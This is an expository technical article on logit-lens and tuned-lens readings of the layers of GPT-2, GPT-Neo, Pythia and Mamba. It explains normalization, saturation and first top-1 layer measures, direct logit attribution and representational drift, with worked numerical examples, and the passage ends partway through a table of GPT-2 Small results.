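# Where in a language model the correct next token first appears: logit-lens readings of Transformers and state-space models

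## Reading a layer's hidden state as a prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. It does this in stages called layers. A small model has about a dozen layers and the largest have more than a hundred, but only the last layer's result becomes output. Since 2020, researchers have been able to turn the intermediate results into predictions with little computation by using the logit lens, which applies the model's own last step to the hidden state after a middle layer. They can then follow a single word through the network and find the first layer at which it is the most probable prediction.

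Researchers first read hidden states as predictions in GPT-2, which is a Transformer, the design behind most well-known chatbots. They have since done the same with state-space models such as Mamba, which keep a compact memory of the earlier text instead of looking back at it. The result is usually one number, such as layer 17 of 24. That number depends on the model and on a few definitions that differ between papers, so two papers can report different layers for the same behaviour without disagreeing.

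### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

Language models work on tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rare ones. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. One run of a model produces one token, so an experiment about "Colosseum" in practice tests only its first fragment. Many researchers therefore pick questions with one-token answers.

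The model first looks up a vector for each token in the text, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total at one token position is called the residual stream, or hidden state. Its value after layer $\ell$ is $h_\ell$, where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $L$ is the number of layers.

After layer $L$ comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that turns the final state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own column in this matrix. Its logit is the dot product of that column with the normalized state, so a token scores high when the state points its way. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

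$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The model does this at every position, predicting the token that follows. Researchers therefore look at the last token of the prompt to find where the answer to a question appears.

### What a layer adds

Almost all current models use pre-normalization. Normalization brings a vector to a standard size, and in a pre-normalized model each layer normalizes a copy of the stream, computes its update from the copy, and adds the update to the original:

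$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Some older models normalize the sum after every addition. Each layer then rescales everything the earlier layers added, so the final state is no longer a plain sum of contributions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that lens methods are meant mainly for the pre-normalized design, which is by far the more common among leading models.

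In a Transformer, the update $F_\ell$ consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network. At each position, attention compares a query vector with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted average of the corresponding value vectors. Information passes between positions only in this step. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as a sum $\sum_i m_i v_i$, where the vectors $v_i$ are fixed after training and the coefficient $m_i$ measures how well the input matches the $i$-th learned pattern. Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding gives a score for each token. For one vector in GPT-2, the top-scoring tokens include "drinks", "coffee",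 "tea" and "soda".

A Transformer layer makes two additions to the hidden state, so one can also take a reading between them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes one reading before attention and one before the feed-forward network, so its readings are half a layer apart.

A Mamba layer has a single block in place of the two. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who published the design in 2023, have the layer project the normalized state into two vectors, call them $x$ and $z$. A short convolution blends $x$ with its values at the few preceding positions. The blend goes into a selective recurrence, which keeps a memory $s$ of fixed size and updates it at each position $t$. In simplified form:

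$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

Here $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, $B_t$ how much of the current input enters it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. All three depend on the current input. This dependence is the "selective" part, and with it the layer can keep a name over a long stretch of text but drop a filler word at once. The other vector, $z$, acts as a gate. It passes through a smooth non-linear function and then multiplies $y$ element by element, which can shut off parts of $y$. A final matrix maps the product back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

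Attention can read any earlier position, whereas the recurrence can use only what remains in $s$. Hybrid models combine the two. All three designs add their updates to a residual stream, so the same lens works on all of them.

In what follows, "hidden state" always means the residual stream. Papers on state-space models often use the term for the memory $s$, which the logit lens does not read. A fact can be stored in the memory of a Mamba layer, or at the position of an earlier word in a Transformer, while the state at the last position shows no trace of it. The lens can detect the fact only after some layer has written it into the residual stream at the position being studied.

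### Setting the later updates to zero

Because every layer adds to the stream, the final state is the state after any layer $\ell$ plus all the updates still to come:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

The model normalizes this once more and applies the unembedding, so its output logits are

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)\, W_U$$

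Now set the sum to zero. What remains is the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

Belrose and colleagues derive the lens this way, as do Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. After the last layer nothing is left to drop, so the lens reproduces the model's output exactly.

Zero is a convenient value for the missing updates, but not necessarily the right one. As Belrose and colleagues note, the later layers' updates may well have an average far from zero, and the network may have learned to depend on that average. Removing it then gives the unembedding a kind of vector that it never received in training. The later updates also depend on $h_\ell$, so a middle layer may hold the answer in a form that the next ten layers would convert into the right token. The lens leaves out that conversion. The tuned lens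 partly compensates with a trained correction at each layer, and the Jacobian lens with the average first-order effect of a layer's state on the final one.

Some researchers deliberately use the plain logit lens. Curth and colleagues want to measure how close the residual stream is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, and a correction that anticipates later processing would obscure this. *VISIT* (2023) uses the plain lens for a similar reason, since it studies the model's interim hypotheses rather than the best match with the final output. Under this reading, if the correct token ranks low at layer 10, the answer is not yet in output format, though it may be present in another format.

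### Why the normalization has to stay in

Quite a few papers write the lens without $\mathrm{Norm}$. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives it as $W_U h_\ell$, and *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) drops the final normalization from its analysis for simplicity. Others keep the normalization, including *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit for the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

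Normalizing the hidden state before computing the logits can change both the probabilities and which token ranks first. RMSNorm, the kind used in Llama and Mamba, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, the gain. Suppose a hidden state has just two coordinates, (3, 2), and that token A's logit is the first coordinate and token B's the second. Without normalization, the softmax gives A a probability of 73%. Dividing by the root mean square, 2.55, changes the logits to 1.18 and 0.78, which lowers A's probability to 60%. With gains of 0.5 and 1, the logits become 0.59 and 0.78, and B is now more likely than A.

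So the division changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens, while the gain can change the order. If the stream had been (30, 20), the raw reading would have given A over 99.99%, but the normalized reading (before the gain) would still have given it 60%. A stream tends to get longer as updates accumulate, and this alone can make raw probabilities rise with depth. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned offset, and either step can reorder the tokens.

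Leaving out RMSNorm is harmless only if its gain has already been multiplied into $W_U$, in which case the omission changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. Geva and colleagues omit the normalization from their formulas and checked that their findings hold with it. But those findings are about how updates promote tokens, so their check doesn't justify skipping the normalization when the result is a layer number.

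### Measures of position

For one prompt and one target token, the lens is applied after every layer. The target's probability is what the softmax assigns to it, and its rank is one plus the number of tokens with a higher logit. Rank therefore depends on the other tokens' probabilities as well as the target's. A target with 5% ranks first if no other token has more than 4%, but a target with 45% ranks second if another token has 50%.

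There are several ways to use token ranks to pick out a single layer. The first top-$k$ layer is the earliest layer at which the target is among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. With $k = 1$, this is the first top-1 layer, where the target first ranks highest. Neither definition takes later layers into account. The saturation layer is the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same through to the output.

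The idea of saturation comes from Geva and colleagues, and later papers have made it more precise in different ways. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, require saturation to occur before the last layer. In their experiments they also keep only tokens that saturate within the first 85% of the layers, because they study what happens after saturation. This is reasonable for their purpose, but we can learn little about tokens in general from an average that excludes those that saturate late. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses the name "settling layer" and allows the last layer to count, so every token has one.

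To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers divide the layer number by the total number of layers and call the result relative depth. This is necessary for comparing Mamba with Transformers, because Mamba's layers are smaller units and a Mamba model has about twice as many of them as a Transformer of similar size. Relative depth also depends on whether layer numbering starts at 0 or 1. *Dancing Tokens* starts at 0, so its layer 3 is the fourth layer. This shifts the result by only about 2% of the depth in a 48-layer model, but by 8% in a 12-layer one.

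The choice of which tokens to rank also matters. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and ranks only the four answer options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. For their puzzles about family relationships, Curth and colleagues report one ranking over the whole vocabulary and another over fourteen words such as "aunt" and "grandson". The right answer can rank first among a small set of candidates at a layer where an unrelated token ranks first in the whole vocabulary.

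### The correct token and the final token

Each of these measures tracks a target token, which is either the correct token or the final token. The correct token is the true answer or, in running text, the token that came next. The final token is the one the model outputs. The first top-1 layer usually refers to the correct token, while saturation refers to the final token, whether or not it is correct.

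In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) track the token that the model finally outputs. For factual questions, they report only the cases that the model gets right, where this is also the correct token. In other cases, tracking the output token can give very different results from tracking the correct one. When Curth and colleagues gave Phi-4-Reasoning stories that chain ten family relationships, the correct word ranked first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank line of underscores. In those cases, tracking the output token would have measured the depth at which the underscores became the top prediction. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model had been trained to expect another prompt format.

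The correct token often doesn't rank first at any layer. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) ran GPT-2 Small over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and used the tuned lens to find the layer where each correct token first ranked first. For 53% of tokens, there was no such layer. The model's final output was correct for 39%, so the remaining 8% or so ranked first at some earlier layer but not at the output.

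The average depends largely on how one treats the 53% of tokens that never rank first. If the starting vector counts as layer 0 and the twelve layers are numbered 1 to 12, Balogh's shares imply that the tokens that do rank first get there at layer 6.6 on average. Counting the rest as layer 12, a common way of handling missing values, raises the average to 9.5. The first figure describes only the easier half of the text and the second rests partly on an assumed value, so it seems best to report separately the share of tokens that never rank first. Some of the tokens that never rank first do meet a looser threshold. In Mamba-2, according to *Density Field State Space Models* (2026), the right answers to prompts about capital cities levelled off at ranks 3 to 5, so they have a first top-5 layer but no first top-1 layer.

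### One trajectory, three answers

Suppose a model has six layers and the correct token's rank develops like this:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4,000 | 300 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The correct token enters the top 10 at layer 3 and first reaches top-1 at layer 4. Another token outranks it at layer 5, so it saturates only at layer 6. Layers 3, 4 and 6 are at relative depths of 0.5, 0.67 and 1, and each is a fair answer to where the correct token first appears. Under the rule of Lioubashevski and colleagues, the example has no saturation event and drops out of the sample.

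If the last rank were 2 instead of 1, and the rival from layer 5 kept the lead, the correct token's first top-1 layer would still be 4. The saturation layer would become 5, but it would mark where the model settles on the wrong answer, so a study restricted to questions that the model answers correctly would exclude this example.

The first top-1 layer can easily be too early by chance. If an early layer ranks "the" first whatever the context, it counts as the first top-1 layer every time the next word happens to be "the". Saturation can instead come too late, since one brief swap between two nearly equal candidates near the end can delay it by many layers. It therefore helps to report both kinds of measure. Gupta and colleagues recorded both the first and the last time that the final token crossed a given rank, and found the same qualitative pattern in their factual questions.

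### Probes and patching

Researchers often use two other methods alongside lens readings. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states. A probe can find information that the lens misses, but it needs labels fixed in advance, and the Bau Lab warns on a course page that a probe's results may not reflect how the model does the task it was trained for.

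Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run and measures how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If replacing one of its hidden states with one from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes it output "Paris", then that state was enough to change the answer.

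## GPT-2: the first layer-by-layer readings

The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 forum post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had been working with GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The post dealt with the prediction available after each layer, at a time when most research on the inside of Transformers dealt with attention. A reader later pointed out that the paper *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* had used nearly the same technique a few months earlier on BERT, a Transformer that fills in missing words.

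### Twenty tokens through 48 layers

The post used the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. The input was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which appeared after GPT-2 and so can't have been in its training data. Two charts cover twenty consecutive tokens from the middle of the abstract, and the model received all the preceding text as input.

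Each column of a chart is one position in the text, with the input token at the bottom and the actual next token at the top. Each row is a layer, numbered from 0 to 47, with every other layer omitted to save space. Each cell shows the token that the lens ranks first at that position and layer. Outlined cells match the model's final prediction, so the saturation layer is where the unbroken run of outlines up to the top row begins. An asterisk marks the columns where the final prediction was correct.

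Many of the early top tokens are wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an" the lens gives "enormous" at some layers. After "aut" it gives "oreceptor" and then "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "175" it gives "million" and then a comma, which is the model's final prediction. The abstract has "billion".

According to nostalgebraist, the readings usually begin as nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then improve. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction is mostly among the leading candidates, though often not yet first. This description fits the few charts in the post, but twenty tokens and a handful of other passages are too few to show how common the pattern is. The post also gives no average layer at which the top token starts to match the final prediction. The readings used states from before LayerNorm's learned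 gain and offset, which can affect which token ranks first.

Some predictions appeared much later. One prompt opened with "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and explained that they mean a state of matter. Its next sentence began "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma". The word ranked low until the last few layers, which surprised nostalgebraist because it was already in the prompt. But the lens was applied at the second "say", so it could show "plasma" only after attention had copied the word from its earlier position.

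### How quickly the input token disappears

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, so applying the lens to the starting vector returns something very close to the input token. After a single layer, however, the input token was usually no longer the top prediction, so the readings did not shift gradually from the input towards the output.

To measure this, the post used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

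$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P_v \log \frac{P_v}{Q_v}$$

The KL divergence between the final output ($P$) and each layer's reading ($Q$) fell sharply after the first layer and smoothly from then on. A reader objected that KL divergence is not a distance, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. nostalgebraist then added charts with the input as $P$, which still had a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one.

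The added charts also show the input token's rank, which was often in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high for such a large vocabulary. The first "plasma" in the other prompt stayed strikingly high, and nostalgebraist suggested that early layers might preserve rare words for later copying. The "G" and "PT" of "GPT" didn't fit this idea, because they were also rare but fell further. The input token stops being the top prediction almost at once, but the model hasn't necessarily discarded it.

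Another reader found the jump unsurprising. The starting vector allows a prediction from only one word, while the first layer brings in all the preceding text. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, so if the input token stayed top-ranked through the last layer, the model would predict that every word repeats.

### The 2021 notebook

In May 2021, nostalgebraist published a second notebook that applied the lens to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and separated the contributions of attention and feed-forward networks within each layer. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 at various sizes but badly on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with a similar design. Arora, commenting on the notebook, called the lens basically useless on GPT-Neo. For the smaller GPT-Neo models, the lens's top tokens were wildly improbable at every layer before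 the last, apparently because the residual stream takes on the output's format only in the final layer.

The notebook therefore tried a variant that keeps the last layer's update and drops only those in between:

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big)\,W_U$$

This helped, but Belrose and colleagues later judged it only partly successful on GPT-Neo. Researchers therefore need to check whether the plain lens works on the middle layers of each model.

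### What each layer adds to the final logit

The lens shows the running total after a layer. One can also ask how much each layer's own update adds to a token's final logit, which researchers call direct logit attribution. It uses the fact that the final state is a sum. Let $w_v$ be token $v$'s column of the unembedding, with the gain of the final normalization already multiplied in, and let $r$ be the root mean square of the final state. With RMSNorm, the logit is

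$$z_v = \frac{w_v \cdot h_L}{r} = \frac{w_v \cdot h_0}{r} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{w_v \cdot F_k}{r}$$

where $F_k$ is short for the update that layer $k$ makes. Each term on the right belongs to one layer, apart from the first, which belongs to the starting vector.

Suppose a model has three layers and a stream of two numbers. Token A's column picks out the first number and token B's the second. The final state is (7, 1), so $r$ is 5.

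| | Added to the stream | Added to A's logit | Added to B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 | (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | (2, −2) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

After layer 1 the stream is (2, 3) and B ranks first. After layer 2 it is (5, 3) and A ranks first, so layer 2 is A's first top-1 layer. But layer 3 adds more to A's lead over B, 0.8 compared with 0.6 from layer 2. The first top-1 layer is where the running total crosses a threshold, and the largest contribution can come before or after it. Layer 1 raises the logits of A and B by the same amount, so it doesn't change A's lead.

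Normalization makes each layer's share depend on what the other layers add. If layer 3 had added (9, −1), the final state would have been (14, 2) and $r$ would have been 10. Layer 2's contribution to A would then have dropped from 0.6 to 0.3, even though its update was the same. The split is exact only when $r$ is held fixed at its value for the final state. The logit lens instead divides by the root mean square of the state it is reading. After layer 2, that value is 4.12, so A's lens logit is 1.21, whereas the contributions to A so far add up to 1.0. GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which can be done separately for each update, but its offset can't be assigned to any layer.

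*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) separates two effects on the logits from the output of a single attention head, one of several units that run in parallel in an attention step. The output affects the logits directly by passing straight to the unembedding, and indirectly by changing what later layers compute. Attribution counts only the direct effect. Layer 1 in the table contributes nothing directly to A's lead, but layer 3 may have made its update only because of what layer 1 had written.

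### Feed-forward layers as promoters of tokens

Geva and colleagues applied the same additive reasoning at a finer scale by splitting each feed-forward update into its weighted vectors $m_i v_i$. They cited Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for the view of the hidden state as a stream. A weighted vector promotes a token, meaning that adding it raises the token's logit, if its dot product with the token's unembedding column is positive. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the token's odds against any token with an unchanged logit by about 2.7. The promoted token can still fall in rank if other tokens' logits rise more.

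The team first checked whether the vectors promote recognizable groups of words. They sampled 120 vectors from a 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and noted any pattern shared by at least four of them. In GPT-2, 37% of these tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. The figures for WikiLM were 55% and 23%. The researchers think the students missed some patterns, since many tokens are rare words or fragments that are hard to recognize without context.

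Geva and colleagues next examined how a token becomes the top prediction, using 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text and a 24-layer GPT-2. They compared saturation events, where the final prediction takes first place for good, with elimination events, where the leading token drops in rank. At each event, they took the ten largest of the layer's 4,096 weighted vectors and recorded how much each one added to the token's logit. The largest addition averaged 8.5 for tokens that took the lead and 4.0 for tokens that lost it, while the mean addition was 1.3 and 0.1 respectively. They concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, so a leading token falls because others overtake it and seldom because the layer lowers its logit.

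The winners and losers clearly differ, but these numbers don't fully support the conclusion about promotion. Adding the same amount to every logit, as with layer 1 in the table above, doesn't change the softmax output, so a positive score alone doesn't show that a token gained on other tokens. The ten largest vectors also typically make up only about 5% of a layer's total, measured by the sum of the vectors' lengths. An intervention provides better evidence that promotion affects the output. The researchers picked ten vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity measure fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, which means the model became worse at predicting text.

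In the last two layers of GPT-2, by contrast, some of the largest vectors sharply lowered the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to a small set of vectors, 1.7% of the total. Some of these are in the upper layers and promote rare, unlikely tokens. The researchers suggest that they act as "saturation vectors", which pass the prediction along without changing the top candidates, since the prediction is often already settled by then.

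They also counted how often this is so, in 10,000 examples, which supplied the numbers that the 2020 post lacked. Adding up their figures by layer gives the following shares:

| Final prediction in first place for good | GPT-2 (24 layers) | WikiLM (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| By halfway | 12% | 35% |
| By three quarters of the depth | 27% | 54% |
| Only at the last layer | 34% | 15% |

GPT-2 needed 22 of its 24 layers before the top token stopped changing in half of the examples. The 2020 post found a "pretty good guess" much earlier, in the middle of the network. The two results are compatible because a token can be among the top few candidates for many layers before it takes first place for good, and because the post studied a larger model.

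Geva and colleagues think GPT-2 may settle on its prediction later than WikiLM because it spreads the computation over more layers. WikiLM also differs from GPT-2 in its vocabulary of 267,744 whole words and in its training text, which came from the same collection as the test examples. In WikiLM, the team could predict from the largest vectors when saturation had occurred. Stopping there skipped 20% of the layers, and the output matched the full model's in 94% of cases.

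### Does the model refine a guess?

The smooth charts led nostalgebraist to infer that GPT-2 turns its input into a guess about the next token almost immediately and then refines the guess layer by layer. Belrose and colleagues kept this view, calling it "iterative inference", but replaced the plain lens with a trained one. The view is still standard teaching. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening page of a 2026 course, presents the lens as a way to see progressive refinement, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a section on the residual stream and iterative refinement.

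An exchange in the replies to the post hints at another interpretation. One reader asked why a dimension of the hidden state should mean the same thing in different layers, as the lens requires. Another answered, "Because the model has residual connections." Each layer adds to the state it receives, so neighbouring states share most of their content and would give similar readings even if no layer were improving the prediction.

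A smooth trajectory toward the final state is weak evidence for refinement, because adding up updates can produce one even when no update builds on those before it. If 48 updates have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, their running total after $\ell$ updates has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{\ell/48}$ with the final sum, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity is 0.5 after 12 updates, 0.71 after 24 and 0.87 after 36.

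The post cites residual connections and weight decay (a training penalty on the squares of the weights) as reasons the lens works. One change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1, but ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. Training therefore favours many small steps over one large one, which also makes neighbouring layers alike.

But residual connections don't fully explain the charts. If the states merely accumulated unrelated updates, an early top token that differed from the final one should look random, but "enormous" after "GPT-3, an" doesn't. GPT-Neo also has residual connections, yet the logit lens gives poor readings of its middle layers. So something in GPT-2's training must also have put its middle states into a format the unembedding can read.

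Belrose and colleagues tested how far this shared format extends by moving tuned lenses between layers of Pythia 12B, another open Transformer. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, but the loss tended to grow with the distance between layers. Both readings predict this result, whether successive layers update a single prediction in a slowly changing format or neighbouring states are similar simply because they share most of the same sum.

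The two interpretations differ on whether later layers use the earlier guess. In strict refinement, layer 30 uses the candidates present after layer 29 to choose better ones. Alternatively, each layer might add evidence from the text independently of the earlier guess, and the running total would improve just as steadily. Geva and colleagues' promotion results fit either account, since independent evidence would also add to some tokens' logits. Distinguishing the two would require changing the candidates in a middle layer and measuring whether the later updates change in response.

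## GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT: when the direct reading fails

The logit lens suits GPT-2 but not all similar Transformers. Belrose and colleagues found that it fails on models from the GPT-Neo family, which had already been a problem case in the 2021 notebook, and from BLOOM and OPT, two families of open models from 2022. They developed the tuned lens in response.

### What the failures look like

The logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 when GPT-Neo-2.7B read the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. This was true even of the 2021 variant of the lens that keeps the last layer's update. Layer 21 may not be typical, since this was only one passage, but the lens also had high perplexity on GPT-Neo in general.

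BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M failed differently. In more than half of their layers, the top-ranked token was often the input token, which in GPT-2 usually loses first place after one layer. After "The capital of France is", for example, the top-ranked token would be "is". The correct token can't rank first while a different input token does, so it reaches first place late even if the model computed the answer early. If the text repeats a word, as in "a very very long time", the second "very" ranks first from the start because it matches the input token.

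Failures like these are easy to notice. In other models, the same causes may have a weaker effect, shifting the first top-1 layer by a few layers while every reading still looks sensible.

### Drift between layers

The unembedding works on states in the format of the last layer. If an earlier layer represents the same feature in another direction, the lens misreads it. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift and measured it in Pythia 12B with covariance matrices. A layer's covariance matrix records, for every pair of coordinates in the residual stream, how strongly the two vary together across many tokens. They compared the matrices $C_i$ and $C_j$ of two layers by their cosine similarity:

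$$\frac{\langle C_i, C_j\rangle_F}{\|C_i\|_F\,\|C_j\|_F}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the size of each matrix, so a stream that only gets longer with depth doesn't count as drift.

Two coordinates with very high variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison of covariances between layers. After they were removed, similarity declined smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The last layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it, so even a late state can be in the wrong format for the unembedding.

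The outlier coordinates can distort a reading by themselves. Normalization divides the vector by its size, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others, and the logits then depend mostly on that coordinate.

Drift from one layer to the next is small enough for the model to tolerate. Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia 6.9B and found that only deleting the first seriously damaged performance. Deleting any one of the other 31 barely raised perplexity, even though the layers after it then received a state without its update.

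### Bias toward some tokens

Even where the readings look sensible, the lens can give some tokens too much probability at every position. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over all positions in a large sample of text, once for the model's output and once for the lens at layer $\ell$. Call these averages $\bar p(v)$ and $\bar q_\ell(v)$. The bias is the KL divergence between them:

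$$\mathrm{bias}_\ell = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the average probability of a token under the lens is about a sixteenth of its average probability under the model, taking the geometric mean over the tokens the model predicts. The same measure gives only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, although one model is 75 times the size of the other.

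Belrose and colleagues conclude that one can't treat the logit lens's trajectory as a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational person who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. If the lens gives "the" too little probability at layer 10 in every text, one can predict without looking at the text that this probability will rise in later layers, so the rise gives no information about how the model processed that particular text.

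Low bias alone doesn't make a lens good, however. A lens that predicted the output's average word frequencies at every position would have no bias, but it would be useless for finding where an answer appears. Perplexity reveals this problem because it depends on the prediction at each position.

### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens applies two learned corrections before the model's own normalization and unembedding. One is a vector $b_\ell$, which represents the average of the later layers' updates that the logit lens sets to zero. Suppose the state's two coordinates are the logits of "yes" and "no", in that order. The state after a middle layer is (1, 2), so the logit lens ranks "no" first. If the later layers add (3, 0) on average, adding that vector gives (4, 2), and "yes" ranks first.

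The other correction is a matrix $A_\ell$, which handles drift. If the middle layer keeps the evidence for "yes" in the second coordinate and the evidence for "no" in the first, a matrix that swaps the coordinates restores the output format. Together they form an affine map:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer gets its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, while the model stays unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, $A_\ell$ has about 590,000 entries, whereas a separate unembedding would need over 38 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues also tried training new unembeddings, but these took longer and often ended with worse perplexity.

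Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, so the map initially leaves the state as it is. The researchers run the model on ordinary text, record the state after each layer and the final output, and adjust the map to minimize the average KL divergence from the output $p$ to the lens reading $q_\ell$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big]$$

Training fits the lens to the model's whole output distribution and doesn't use the true next token, so the lens also learns to reproduce the model's errors.

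Where possible, the team trained the lenses on part of the validation set from the model's own pretraining and evaluated them on a separate part. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, whose validation sets aren't public, they used the validation set of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The formula doesn't depend on attention, so the method also applies to recurrent models such as Mamba.

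On 16.4 million tokens per model, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case. It also had much less bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B and gave readable predictions in the example where the logit lens failed before layer 21. For GPT-Neo, however, the team kept the last layer's update with both lenses. They tested BLOOM-560M with and without that update, and the tuned lens was better in both cases.

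The improvement seems to come at least partly from correcting drift. When lenses were moved between layers of Pythia 12B, the loss tended to rise more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the rise in loss. Fine-tuning the model seems to matter less. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat version of the same model, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

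### Do the lens and the model use the same directions?

A trained lens could get good perplexity from features that the model itself ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues took the state after layer 18 of Pythia 410M and searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average over the data. They then searched for the next most important direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

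They next removed the same directions from the model's own state, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the output changed. Directions that affected the lens's output more also affected the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but a small one on the model's.

The team also tested whether the lens and the model respond similarly to the same change in the state. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of the state along the ten most important directions with the corresponding part from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

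These tests penalize a lens that relies on irrelevant features, but they are less informative about when the model arrives at an answer. Suppose a state contains "Angola" and "capital" but the model has not yet retrieved "Luanda". Removing the "Angola" direction would change the reading of a lens that has learned to associate "Angola" with "Luanda", and it would also disrupt the later layers that retrieve "Luanda". The test would find a strong match between the two effects, even though the answer came from the later layers.

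### Two lenses on GPT-2 Small

Balogh applied both lenses to the same 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text, so the results show how much the answer depends on the lens. The first two columns of figures give the share of positions where the correct token ranks first after each layer. The last column gives the share where it reaches first place for the first time under the tuned lens.

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | First time top-1 (tuned) |
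|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 4.0% |
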